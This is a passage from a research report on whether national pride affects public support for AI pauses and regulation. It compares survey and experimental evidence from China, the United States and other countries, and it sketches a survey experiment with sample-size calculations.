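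Good news had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, probably because the text and the subsidies were both about saving energy in buildings. A patriotic text could likewise have a strong effect on support for funding the country's AI companies and a weak one on support for restricting them. Studies that measured only support for funding would then make patriotism look like a bigger obstacle to safety rules than it is.

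Bad news also seems to have affected people's broader beliefs more than good news did. People who read about AI's electricity use became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general (−10.5), while the good news made no significant difference to that belief. Similarly, only a warning clearly changed opinions in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that their good news was about technology in buildings, while their bad news was about AI in general, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

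The study's main lesson for research on patriotism is that experiments need to separate national pride from a better opinion of AI. A report of a national AI achievement could lower support for a pause through either one, because it is also good news about the technology. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to compare it with a report of the same achievement that credits no country.

### The missing experiment

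A decisive experiment would vary pride and fear separately. Each participant would read one of four texts:

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An international team uses AI to make a medical breakthrough |
| Achievement | The participant's compatriots make the same breakthrough with their country's own AI |
| Threat | The neutral text, plus a warning that the rival country may soon lead in AI |
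| Both | The achievement text, plus the same warning |

Researchers would then ask half of each group whether they supported a six-month pause on training more powerful AI systems if it applied only to their own country's companies. They would ask the other half about a version of the pause that the rival country would also observe. This gives eight groups in each country. Researchers could ask about licensing and capability limits afterward, though people's answers about the pause might influence these answers.

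Existing survey questions would need some rewording to test whether reciprocity matters. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), respondents rated statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", which doesn't specify what other countries would do. Another statement proposed a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI that is smarter than humans, which would bind everyone. Because the two differ in severity as well as in who has to comply, comparing them couldn't isolate the effect of reciprocity.

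Americans would also have to believe the achievement text. In 2018 only 10% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated American AI research the best in the world, and people who rated China's research gave it slightly higher marks on average. Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center in 2026 were three times as likely to say China was ahead as to say the United States was. Readers might therefore dispute a text that announced American leadership instead of feeling proud, and a report of one specific achievement would be safer.

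Researchers would then have to check whether the texts had worked by asking people about their pride and fear. They would need to ask these questions either after the question about the pause, to avoid influencing the answers to it, or in random order. Brodeur and colleagues instead tested comprehension, by asking people what the text had said about AI's impact.

The main explanations for opposition to safety restrictions predict different results:

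| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Proud people experience any restriction as a national loss | The achievement text lowers support for both versions of the pause |
| People fear that the rival will overtake them | The threat text lowers support for the domestic pause more than for the shared one |
| Proud people resent rules that involve foreigners | The achievement text lowers support mainly for the shared pause |
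| Confident people feel that they can afford to slow down | The achievement text raises support, or weakens the effect of the threat text |

Several of these could be true at once, which is why the experiment needs all eight groups.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose that 60% of people who read the neutral text support the pause, and that researchers want to detect a fall to 55%. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it is real, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

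n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Because that difference is squared, halving it would roughly quadruple the required sample.

Eight groups of 1,530 make 12,240 people in each country, or 24,480 in total. The sample in each country would also be just large enough to test whether the achievement text affected responses to the domestic and shared pauses differently. This test compares two effects, each with its own random error, so detecting a five-point difference requires about 3,030 people in each of four groups. Combining participants who did and didn't read the warning would provide 3,060 per group.

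Most experiments on AI opinion are much smaller. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a 2026 trial registered by Cornell University researchers, plans for 250 people in each main group. If 60% of its control group supported a policy, comparing two such groups would reliably detect only shifts of about 12 points or more. That may be enough for the trial's purposes, but smaller shifts can matter politically when opinion is closely divided.

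A large enough experiment is feasible, though. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, but it varied the features of AI policies, not patriotic messages.

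Participants would not cost much either. If researchers lost about 15% of their sample to dropouts and inattention, as Brodeur and colleagues expected to, they would have to recruit 14,400 Americans to keep 12,240. At the $0.75 that Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant, this would cost $10,800 before the recruitment platform's fees. A sample representative of the whole population would cost more, as would a second interview a few weeks later to see whether any effect had lasted.

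The Chinese half of the study would be harder to run. Researchers would need permission to ask about limits on a technology that the government promotes, and respondents might hide their real views.

Even a large experiment would measure only the effect of reading one more text, so a null result would not rule out a gradual effect from years of similar messages. Researchers could partly address this by interviewing the same people before and after a real national breakthrough, such as DeepSeek's in January 2025. They would lose random assignment but see how people respond to weeks of celebration instead of a paragraph.

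## Does pride in Chinese AI make people in China less willing to accept limits?

Surveys have not shown that pride in Chinese AI makes people in China less willing to accept limits. The surveys that covered a pause and government regulation didn't measure pride, but they found Chinese respondents divided over a pause and strongly in favour of regulation. China's leaders have tended to tighten AI rules when they felt confident about the country's technology and relax them when they thought it was behind, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pride simply made people reject limits.

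### Students who want regulation but not a pause

On 18–20 April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, China's two most prestigious, whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems. Of these students, 35% agreed, 43% disagreed, and 21% were neutral or unsure. In a similar YouGov poll in 2023, about 60% of Americans supported a pause, but a sample of elite students is hard to compare with one of American adults.

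Because the pause would have applied everywhere, students had less reason to fear that China would fall behind by observing it. But the pause would still have preserved an American lead, and some students may have doubted that other countries would comply.

Many of the students may also have seen little need for a pause. Only 17% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and the students ranked it last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can oppose a pause without feeling any pride in Chinese AI.

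The same students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, by 85% to 6%. At least 29% of all students, or about two thirds of the pause's opponents, must therefore have favoured regulation while opposing the pause. Most of the students who were optimistic about AI also wanted regulation. Since 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, at least 65% of all students must have held both views.

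The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation in Beijing, had asked about a pause a year earlier. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), which it produced with the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports answers from 566 people who had completed an online questionnaire by 4 April 2023. They came from most of China's provinces and a range of professions, but 92% already knew about large AI models, so they were hardly typical of the country.

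Of these respondents, 27% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted a six-month pause on all large models. A further 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause wouldn't work. The students surveyed a year later couldn't choose that last answer. If everyone who chose it in the earlier survey had instead opposed a pause, opposition would have been 60%. Among the students, 43% were opposed, which is between 31% and 60%, so the two surveys aren't evidence that opinion changed over that year.

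As in the student survey, people who rejected a pause usually accepted other rules. Ninety-one percent of respondents wanted to make an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for every large model used in social services. Support was 83% even among those who opposed the pause.

Opponents of the pause mostly said that large models were beneficial, that China could govern AI without stopping its development, that a real halt was impossible, or that people overestimated the technology. The main reasons listed do not include national pride or competition with the United States. A nationalist could have welcomed the pause, because no Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4 at the time. It would mainly have stopped American companies and given Chinese ones time to catch up.

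Both surveys predate DeepSeek's success in January 2025, so they don't measure how people responded to the celebrations that followed. More recent figures mostly measure general optimism. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese people said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The New York Times traces that figure to a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, over 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. Neither figure can be read as opposition to limits, as the 2024 student survey shows.

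Chinese people may also be growing less relaxed about AI. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that fears of losing jobs to AI have risen sharply over the past two years, among officials as well as the public. The government has responded with limits. According to openDemocracy, labour arbitration authorities ruled in 2025 that companies must retrain or reassign workers before replacing them with AI. A worker could be proud of DeepSeek and still welcome that rule.

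### A slowdown that sounded like containment

During 2026, people in China heard much more about slowing AI down, and state media presented the idea as an American attempt to hold China back. Zhuang (2026), with Matt Sheehan, traces the reaction in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* In June and July, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said safety might require slower development. Some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but the government didn't respond officially.

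In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Within days, China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering" and the *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

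The contrast suggests that officials objected more to containment than to slowing down. Amodei's essay also attracted more attention than the earlier statements, which could explain why the government answered it. But Zhuang found that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and mentioned the slowdown only briefly. Similarly, in the Polish surveys on logging, resentment of outside interference seemed to matter more than pride in the forest.

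Outside the government, Zhuang found scepticism in China's technology and policy circles but not outright rejection. Many doubted Amodei's motives or thought a slowdown wouldn't work, but some influential policy experts were interested. Others are firmly against a slowdown. In *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount".

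These are the views of experts and officials, and the public may think differently. But the coverage complicates any new Chinese survey about a pause, because respondents may associate the idea with American sanctions. Researchers could separate resentment of foreigners from opposition to the policy by telling half the respondents that Chinese scientists had proposed a pause and the other half that an American company had.

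### Pride in using Chinese AI

The best direct evidence of pride comes from a small interview study, *Which AI do you trust?*, in Melbourne Asia Review. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular users of AI in Shanghai between January and March 2025, as DeepSeek was becoming famous. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools. A high school teacher said that using Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, felt like supporting "our own team". She added, "I feel proud that we have our own AI", even if it performed no better than ChatGPT.

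Other interviewees preferred Chinese AI for more practical reasons. An office worker wanted her data to stay in China because she could seek legal protection there if something went wrong, but wouldn't know whom to complain to if it leaked to the United States. Her preference for Chinese AI depended partly on the rules that govern it, so she might well welcome stricter ones.

Some users trusted Chinese AI for one purpose but not another. A graduate student used DeepSeek because she feared that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer said that Chinese chatbots gave preset answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms.

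The interviews show that some people feel this kind of pride, but 20 volunteers from one rich city can't show how common it is. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) covers 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Between February and April 2025, participants used scales from 1 to 5 to rate their confidence in the competence of DeepSeek and ChatGPT and their emotional trust in each, such as their willingness to share feelings with it.

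Participants also rated their trust in the institutions that govern AI, for example whether the officials responsible were trustworthy. The table compares people whose trust was one standard deviation below average with people whose trust was one standard deviation above.

| Type of trust in the AI | Trust in institutions | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
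| Emotional | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Confidence in competence | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Confidence in competence | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |

People who trusted the institutions more gave DeepSeek a much larger advantage, especially in emotional trust. Huang and colleagues suggest that these users see a domestic model as an extension of national identity. But they didn't measure national identity or pride, so this is a guess.

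Part of the pattern may reflect a general tendency to trust. People with high institutional trust were also more confident in ChatGPT's competence, by 0.24 points, even though Chinese officials don't supervise ChatGPT. That is about half the difference for DeepSeek (0.45). The researchers also didn't manipulate trust, so causation could run in either direction. Good experiences with DeepSeek might make people think better of the officials who oversee it.

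Both studies are about using AI, not restricting it. A person who trusts DeepSeek because she trusts its regulator might accept any new rules the regulator proposes, or might assume the existing rules are enough.

### Why are people in China optimistic about AI?

Pride is only one possible explanation for Chinese optimism about AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, suggested that the optimism comes from everyday benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change, and didn't mention pride. Official attempts to stir up enthusiasm can also fail. Asterisk, an American magazine, describes how state media remade "New Boy", a much-loved 1999 song about Windows 98 and a bright future, as "New Bot" in January 2026 to celebrate AI and robotics. The remake wasn't a hit, and people kept listening to the original.

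Memories of economic growth are a strong alternative to national pride as an explanation for optimism about AI in China. Middle-aged technology entrepreneurs told a writer for openDemocracy that they ate meat once a year as children and earned $10 a month as graduates. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and had built 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. Someone who has seen new technology improve life this much might be optimistic about AI whichever country made it.

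But many people remember the same years differently. More than 24 million workers in state companies had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, many of them in the industrial north-east. Asterisk argues that people learned from the layoffs to embrace each new technology for fear of what would happen if they didn't. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent.

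People with this anxiety worry about losing out to their neighbours, not about China losing to the United States, so it differs from the fear of falling behind that American pollsters measure. It could make them accept a pause that applied to everyone at once, since nobody would gain by continuing. It could also make them ignore restrictions they think others will break. People rushed to install OpenClaw even though the state had repeatedly warned of its security risks. A warning is much weaker than a ban, but the rush suggests that people who support regulation in a survey won't necessarily act cautiously.

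Asterisk also points out that the usual polls can't separate enthusiasm from resignation. A person who says AI has more benefits than drawbacks may like it, or may only think it is too important to miss. It would help to ask separately whether AI will benefit the country and whether it will benefit the respondent. Someone who answered yes to the first and no to the second might be proud of Chinese AI and still want protection from it.

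Trust in the state may explain both the optimism and the support for rules. openDemocracy reports that even many sceptics leave the technology's future to the Communist Party. People who believe the official message that the Party will manage AI's dangers have little reason to fear the technology, object to government rules or demand a pause themselves. This explanation fits the student survey best because it accounts for optimism, strong support for government regulation and weak support for a pause. But Corvino and Li didn't ask students how much they trusted the government, so the fit is only suggestive.

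Censorship also makes AI look better than it would in an open debate. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the authorities have removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an isolated "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Some criticism gets through. openDemocracy describes widespread anger at iQIYI, a streaming company, for licensing actors' likenesses for AI-generated programmes. But people who rarely read about AI's failures may sincerely see little need for limits.

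### How many people hide their views?

Preference falsification, unlike censorship, affects what people are willing to say rather than what they believe. Because the Chinese government both promotes and regulates AI, survey respondents could be understating their support for a pause and overstating their support for government regulation.

Corvino and Li acknowledge this problem. Their survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and some may have worried that the authorities could identify them. The questions about regulation and about cooperation with the United States were the most politically sensitive, and the most popular answers to both matched the government's position.

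But the students don't seem to have simply repeated official views. When they ranked the risks of AI, 27% put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk, although the Chinese state is a major user of AI surveillance. Surveys on other subjects have also found disagreement with official policy. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that only a little over half of respondents backed Beijing's economic aid to North Korea.

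Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide a particular view. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should pause the development of more powerful AI". An individual's total usually doesn't reveal what they think of the sensitive statement, but the difference between the groups' averages shows roughly what share of people agree with it.

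Suppose people who see four statements agree with 2.10 on average, and people who see five agree with 2.45. The estimated support for a pause is then:

2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35, or 35%

If only 20% of a similar sample supported a pause when asked directly, about 15% of people would appear to be hiding their support.

The method doesn't hide the view of anyone who agrees with all five statements, so the harmless statements must be chosen so that few people accept them all. Respondents must also believe that the researchers can't work out their answers, and the extra statement mustn't change how they judge the others.

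List experiments also need large samples, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the totals had a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with Corvino and Li's 1,028 students, split evenly, would have this margin of error:

1.96 × √(1/514 + 1/514) ≈ 0.12

The margin of error is 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 for a direct question. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 17,000 people. Finding out whether proud people secretly oppose a pause would be even harder, because researchers would have to compare proud and less proud respondents, and people may also exaggerate their pride.

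A list experiment can reveal opinions that people hide, but it wouldn't correct for censorship, because it can't show what people would think if they could read more about AI's dangers.

### Do Chinese leaders regulate more when they feel confident?

Decisions by China's leaders, which are easier to observe than private opinions, don't fit a simple theory in which pride leads to looser limits. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, divide recent AI policy into four periods and argue that the Communist Party tightens control over technology when it feels strong and prioritizes growth when it feels vulnerable.

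| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Steady growth of around 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and a crackdown on technology companies |
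| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Looser rules to help companies catch up |
| Since early 2025 | Close to the best in the world after DeepSeek | Weak, with investors cautious | More controls, but also a drive to use AI throughout the economy |

The clearest example of loosening came in 2023. In April, regulators published draft rules requiring developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Chinese scholars publicly proposed softer wording, and companies such as Baidu lobbied for changes. The final version in July adopted many of their suggestions. "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," the title of an analysis by the scholar Zhang Linghan, summed up the new mood.

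DeepSeek's success then led the government to both support AI companies and tighten control over them. Officials invited leading AI developers to high-level meetings and encouraged local governments to use their models. But provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. From September 2025, new national rules required companies to label AI-generated content.

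The treatment of DeepSeek suggests how national pride could lead to more restrictions. The more a government values a company as a national asset, the more reason it has to guard it. But these controls protect secrets rather than the public, and a government that guards its best developers this closely may be especially reluctant to pause their work.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Between 2017 and 2020 there was less AI in daily life to regulate. By the time the crackdown began, algorithms were choosing news and entertainment for hundreds of millions of people, which the Party saw as a threat to its control of information. Xi Jinping was also consolidating his power and campaigning against inequality. The government might have introduced the rules then even if its leaders had felt less confident.

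The economy is another possible explanation, because a government can burden companies more easily when growth is strong. Singer and Sheehan argue that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, which would make their effects hard to separate. But their own figures suggest two partial exceptions. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was only 2.3%, and regulators softened the generative AI rules in 2023, when growth had recovered to 5.4%. In both years, policy followed confidence in technology more closely than it followed growth. However, the pandemic distorted the annual figures, and youth unemployment was 21.3% in June 2023, so officials still had good reason to worry about the economy.

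The period since DeepSeek is a better test, because confidence in Chinese AI has risen while the economy has remained weak. The evidence so far points towards more regulation but not a halt. *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, describes a report that finds policy moving from development alone to practical use and comprehensive regulation. A week earlier, China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) focused on how to govern AI effectively rather than whether to govern it.

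Even strong official warnings about AI have not recommended a slowdown. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. The article warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slower development.

Confidence therefore seems to make Chinese leaders more willing to impose rules that let companies keep building. Mandatory registration, for example, didn't prevent rapid growth. Companies registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. A pause would be a much harder test of that willingness, and the leadership didn't impose one in any of the four periods.

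It is also unclear how far the public shares its leaders' reasoning. A confident government may regulate AI both because it thinks the industry can withstand the rules and because it wants more power. Many of the rules gave the Party more control over information, which benefits officials but not ordinary citizens, so a proud citizen has only the first reason to support them. But if people in China take their cues on AI from the government, they may accept tighter rules when it is confident, largely regardless of their own pride.

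## How do attitudes differ between the leading AI powers and other countries?

In one survey, people in China and the United States were less keen on international AI rules than people in five other countries, but there is little evidence that national pride explains the difference. People in the two countries don't object to regulation in general, since agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, followed by the United Kingdom and the United States.

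### Nine choices between two AI policies

These results come from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a conjoint experiment by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, which varied at random:

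- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against harm from AI or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They then chose the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

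Lundgren and Tallberg report the choices as marginal means. The marginal mean for safety is the share of safety proposals that people chose, averaged over the other two features. Because people chose one of two proposals each time, a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. Across the seven countries, the marginal mean was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of roughly 12 points. People preferred government over firms and international over national rules by only about 3 points each.

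The 12-point gap understates how often people preferred safety when they could choose it. In about three out of seven pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents couldn't express a preference between safety and innovation. Those pairs pull both marginal means towards 50%. In the other four sevenths, the gap must have been larger:

12.5 × 7 ÷ 4 ≈ 22 points

When one proposal promised safety and the other innovation, people therefore chose safety about 61% of the time.

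The first column of the table gives each country's average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The other columns give the gaps in marginal means, in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the second option.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
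| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | 7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 5.4 |

### Why was the preference for safety so weak in China?

The Chinese preference for safety narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). The sample was large enough to give a margin of error of only about 1.4 points either way, so the true gap is unlikely to be more than 3 points, compared with 17 in the United States. Chinese respondents were almost indifferent between the two purposes. The Indian result is less certain, with a margin of about 3.2 points, partly because the survey weights counted a few less educated respondents up to 17 times as much as the average person.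 Without the weights, the preference for safety was significant in both countries.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about economic growth from technology, because both countries have large AI industries and are still developing. Optimism is another possible explanation. Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, and across the whole sample people who saw less risk in AI had a weaker preference for safety. That optimism could come partly from pride, but it could also come from the memories of rapid growth described in the previous section.

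China ranked first in general support for regulation partly because of who answered the survey. Only 11% of its respondents were in the lowest income group, compared with 54% in the United Kingdom, and people with higher incomes supported regulation more in every country. After adjusting for income, age, education and several attitudes, Chinese support was 0.30 points below British support and almost identical to American support. The question also didn't mention a specific rule, such as a pause.

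### Do the leading powers resist outside rules out of pride?

The experiment didn't measure pride. Readers could take the last column of the table as evidence that people in the two leading AI powers are too proud to let other countries write their rules, but several of the experiment's results fit this explanation badly.

Chinese respondents clearly preferred national rules, while Americans had no preference. The gap between the two countries was 4.4 points, larger than the 3.8-point gap between the United States and Germany. The 3-point gap between the United States and the United Kingdom could be due to chance.

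Two countries are also too few to show that AI leadership is the cause. If the seven countries had been ranked at random, the United States and China would have taken the bottom two places about 5% of the time, since there are 21 possible pairs. Chance is therefore not a very good explanation, but many others remain. Both countries also have the world's largest economies and military budgets, either of which might make people less willing to accept international rules.

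Germany, India and the United Kingdom are also in the top ten of the AI ranking that Lundgren and Tallberg used to choose countries, and people in all three preferred international rules. If pride explains the pattern, it must matter only in the top two countries, yet many Americans don't think their country is ahead.

Three other explanations predict much the same pattern:

- **Self-interest.** Strict international rules would probably cost most to the countries with the strongest AI companies. People can object to that cost without feeling that it insults the nation.
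- **Sovereignty.** Respondents who would give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems preferred international AI rules, while those who wouldn't had almost no preference. That question didn't mention AI, so it probably measures a general attitude to international cooperation.
- **Trust in government.** People who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for rules written by governments rather than companies. They might also prefer their own government to an international body.

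It is hard to separate pride from self-interest and fear of a rival by comparing countries. Comparing individuals works better. In RAND's American survey, concern about China was associated with a larger shift away from multinational oversight than the wish to lead was. Lundgren and Tallberg could make a similar comparison with data they already have. They asked people whether they felt more like citizens of their country or of the world, but they don't report how the answers relate to support for international rules. If national attachment made no difference to that support, the pride explanation would look weaker, although national attachment isn't the same as pride in AI.

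Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for AI in warfare, the area where support for international rules was highest in most other countries. Concern about national security could explain this, because international rules on military AI might require inspections or reveal secrets. The Chinese government has publicly called for global AI governance since 2023, while insisting on respect for national sovereignty, so respondents weren't simply repeating official policy.

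Chinese opposition to international rules was mild. According to the published coefficients, Chinese respondents would choose international safety rules written by governments about 54% of the time against a randomly chosen alternative, and Americans would do so 60% of the time. Making the rules national would raise the Chinese figure to only 58%. But the proposals didn't say which countries would take part, how anyone would check compliance, or whether the rules would slow AI development. People who chose international rules may have imagined common standards for workplace software rather than a treaty that stops their country's best laboratory from training its next model.

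The race argument also doesn't seem much more persuasive in the United States than in countries further behind. *Radar Pulse*, a poll by the communications consultancy FGS Global, found that 63% of people thought AI safety should take precedence over the global AI race, with similar results in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan. FGS Global advises companies that want to influence the debate about AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for safety. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked people in six countries to choose three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Danes and the Dutch ranked national security above economic well-being, but people in the other four countries, including the United States, ranked economic well-being higher.

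### Limits on particular kinds of AI

People in leading and less advanced countries agree more closely about some limits on AI capabilities. *Beyond Killer Robots* asked people in China, the United States, Taiwan and six European countries about six military uses of AI that differed in whether they could kill and how much humans controlled them. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries, including China and the United States, even though a ban on it would affect their armed forces more than most.

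People may still oppose some limits on military AI. Support for the other uses was higher, and people who saw AI as beneficial or took a tougher line on foreign policy were more favourable. In Europe, distrust of Russia was associated with more support, which looks more like fear of an enemy than pride in a country's technology.

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that showed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China pairs of imaginary algorithms and asked which one should be prohibited. The algorithms varied in seven ways, including whether they discriminated, collected data without consent or threatened the respondent's own job. Both economic and ethical features strongly affected the choices, though their relative importance varied by country. The samples were small and came from online volunteers. The study shows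 that people judge bans by what a system does, but because none of the algorithms had a nationality, it does not show whether people would protect a harmful system because their compatriots built it.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

People's trust in their own country to regulate AI varies with their party politics and general enthusiasm for AI, so it is an imperfect measure of national pride. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's surveys in 25 countries, not including China. In the median country, 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with shares ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

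Only 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI, and almost as many (43%) trusted the European Union. If pride in American AI made people resent outside regulators, we would expect a larger gap. About two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their own country.

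Nationalist voters in Europe were less likely to trust the EU to regulate AI. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted it, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. The gap for France's National Rally was smaller (38% against 52%). Supporters of both parties were more likely than other people to trust the United States as a regulator, so they may object to the EU in particular rather than to foreign rules in general, or they may feel closer politically to Trump's government.

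Trust doesn't explain the differences between countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment very well either. In the six of its seven countries that Pew also surveyed, Indians trusted their own country the most, yet they preferred international rules to national ones by 5.4 points. Americans, with only half as much trust in their own country, had no preference. Trust could still matter in China, where Pew didn't ask about it.

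Some of the differences may come from how pollsters reach people and word the question. *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford HAI, reports an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries that asked about trust in the *government* to regulate AI responsibly. In Germany, 49% trusted the government, while 70% told Pew they trusted their country. The word "country" may have made people think of courts and independent experts as well as politicians. But in Argentina, trust was higher in the Ipsos survey (61%) than in Pew's (33%), so wording can't be the whole explanation. Pew interviewed Argentinians face to face, while online surveys in poorer countries often overrepresent urban, well-educated people.

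Pew repeated its international survey in 2026 with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mix of concern and excitement about AI, with pessimism about jobs and inequality. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that people in several countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, trusted China more than the United States or the EU to regulate AI. An agreement led by China or the United States might therefore be popular in some countries and unpopular in others, whatever people there think of their own country's AI.

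### Excitement about AI doesn't follow national success

The two leading AI powers, China and the United States, are almost at opposite ends of international rankings of excitement about AI. In the Ipsos survey reported by Stanford HAI, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in each country were nervous. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 50% were more concerned than excited, a share no other country exceeded.

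Americans are less excited about AI than Indonesians, whose country has no company comparable to OpenAI or DeepSeek, which suggests that national success in AI is not the main cause of excitement. The Ipsos question was about products and services, and people can be excited about foreign ones. High excitement in China is therefore weak evidence of pride in Chinese AI.

Excitement and nervousness can also rise together. In India, the share of people who were nervous about AI products rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while the share who were excited rose by 2. A 2026 Gallup survey found a similar mixture internationally. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, but *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels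 of worry in Western countries.

### South Korea, India and France

Governments outside the United States and China also present AI as a national project. South Korea, India and France all want a leading place in AI, but their rules differ widely and have no simple relationship to public attitudes.

| Country | More concerned than excited about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI | Trust government to regulate AI | Put innovation before regulation |
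|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 55% | 46% | 70% |
| India | 19% | 89% | 65% | 46% |
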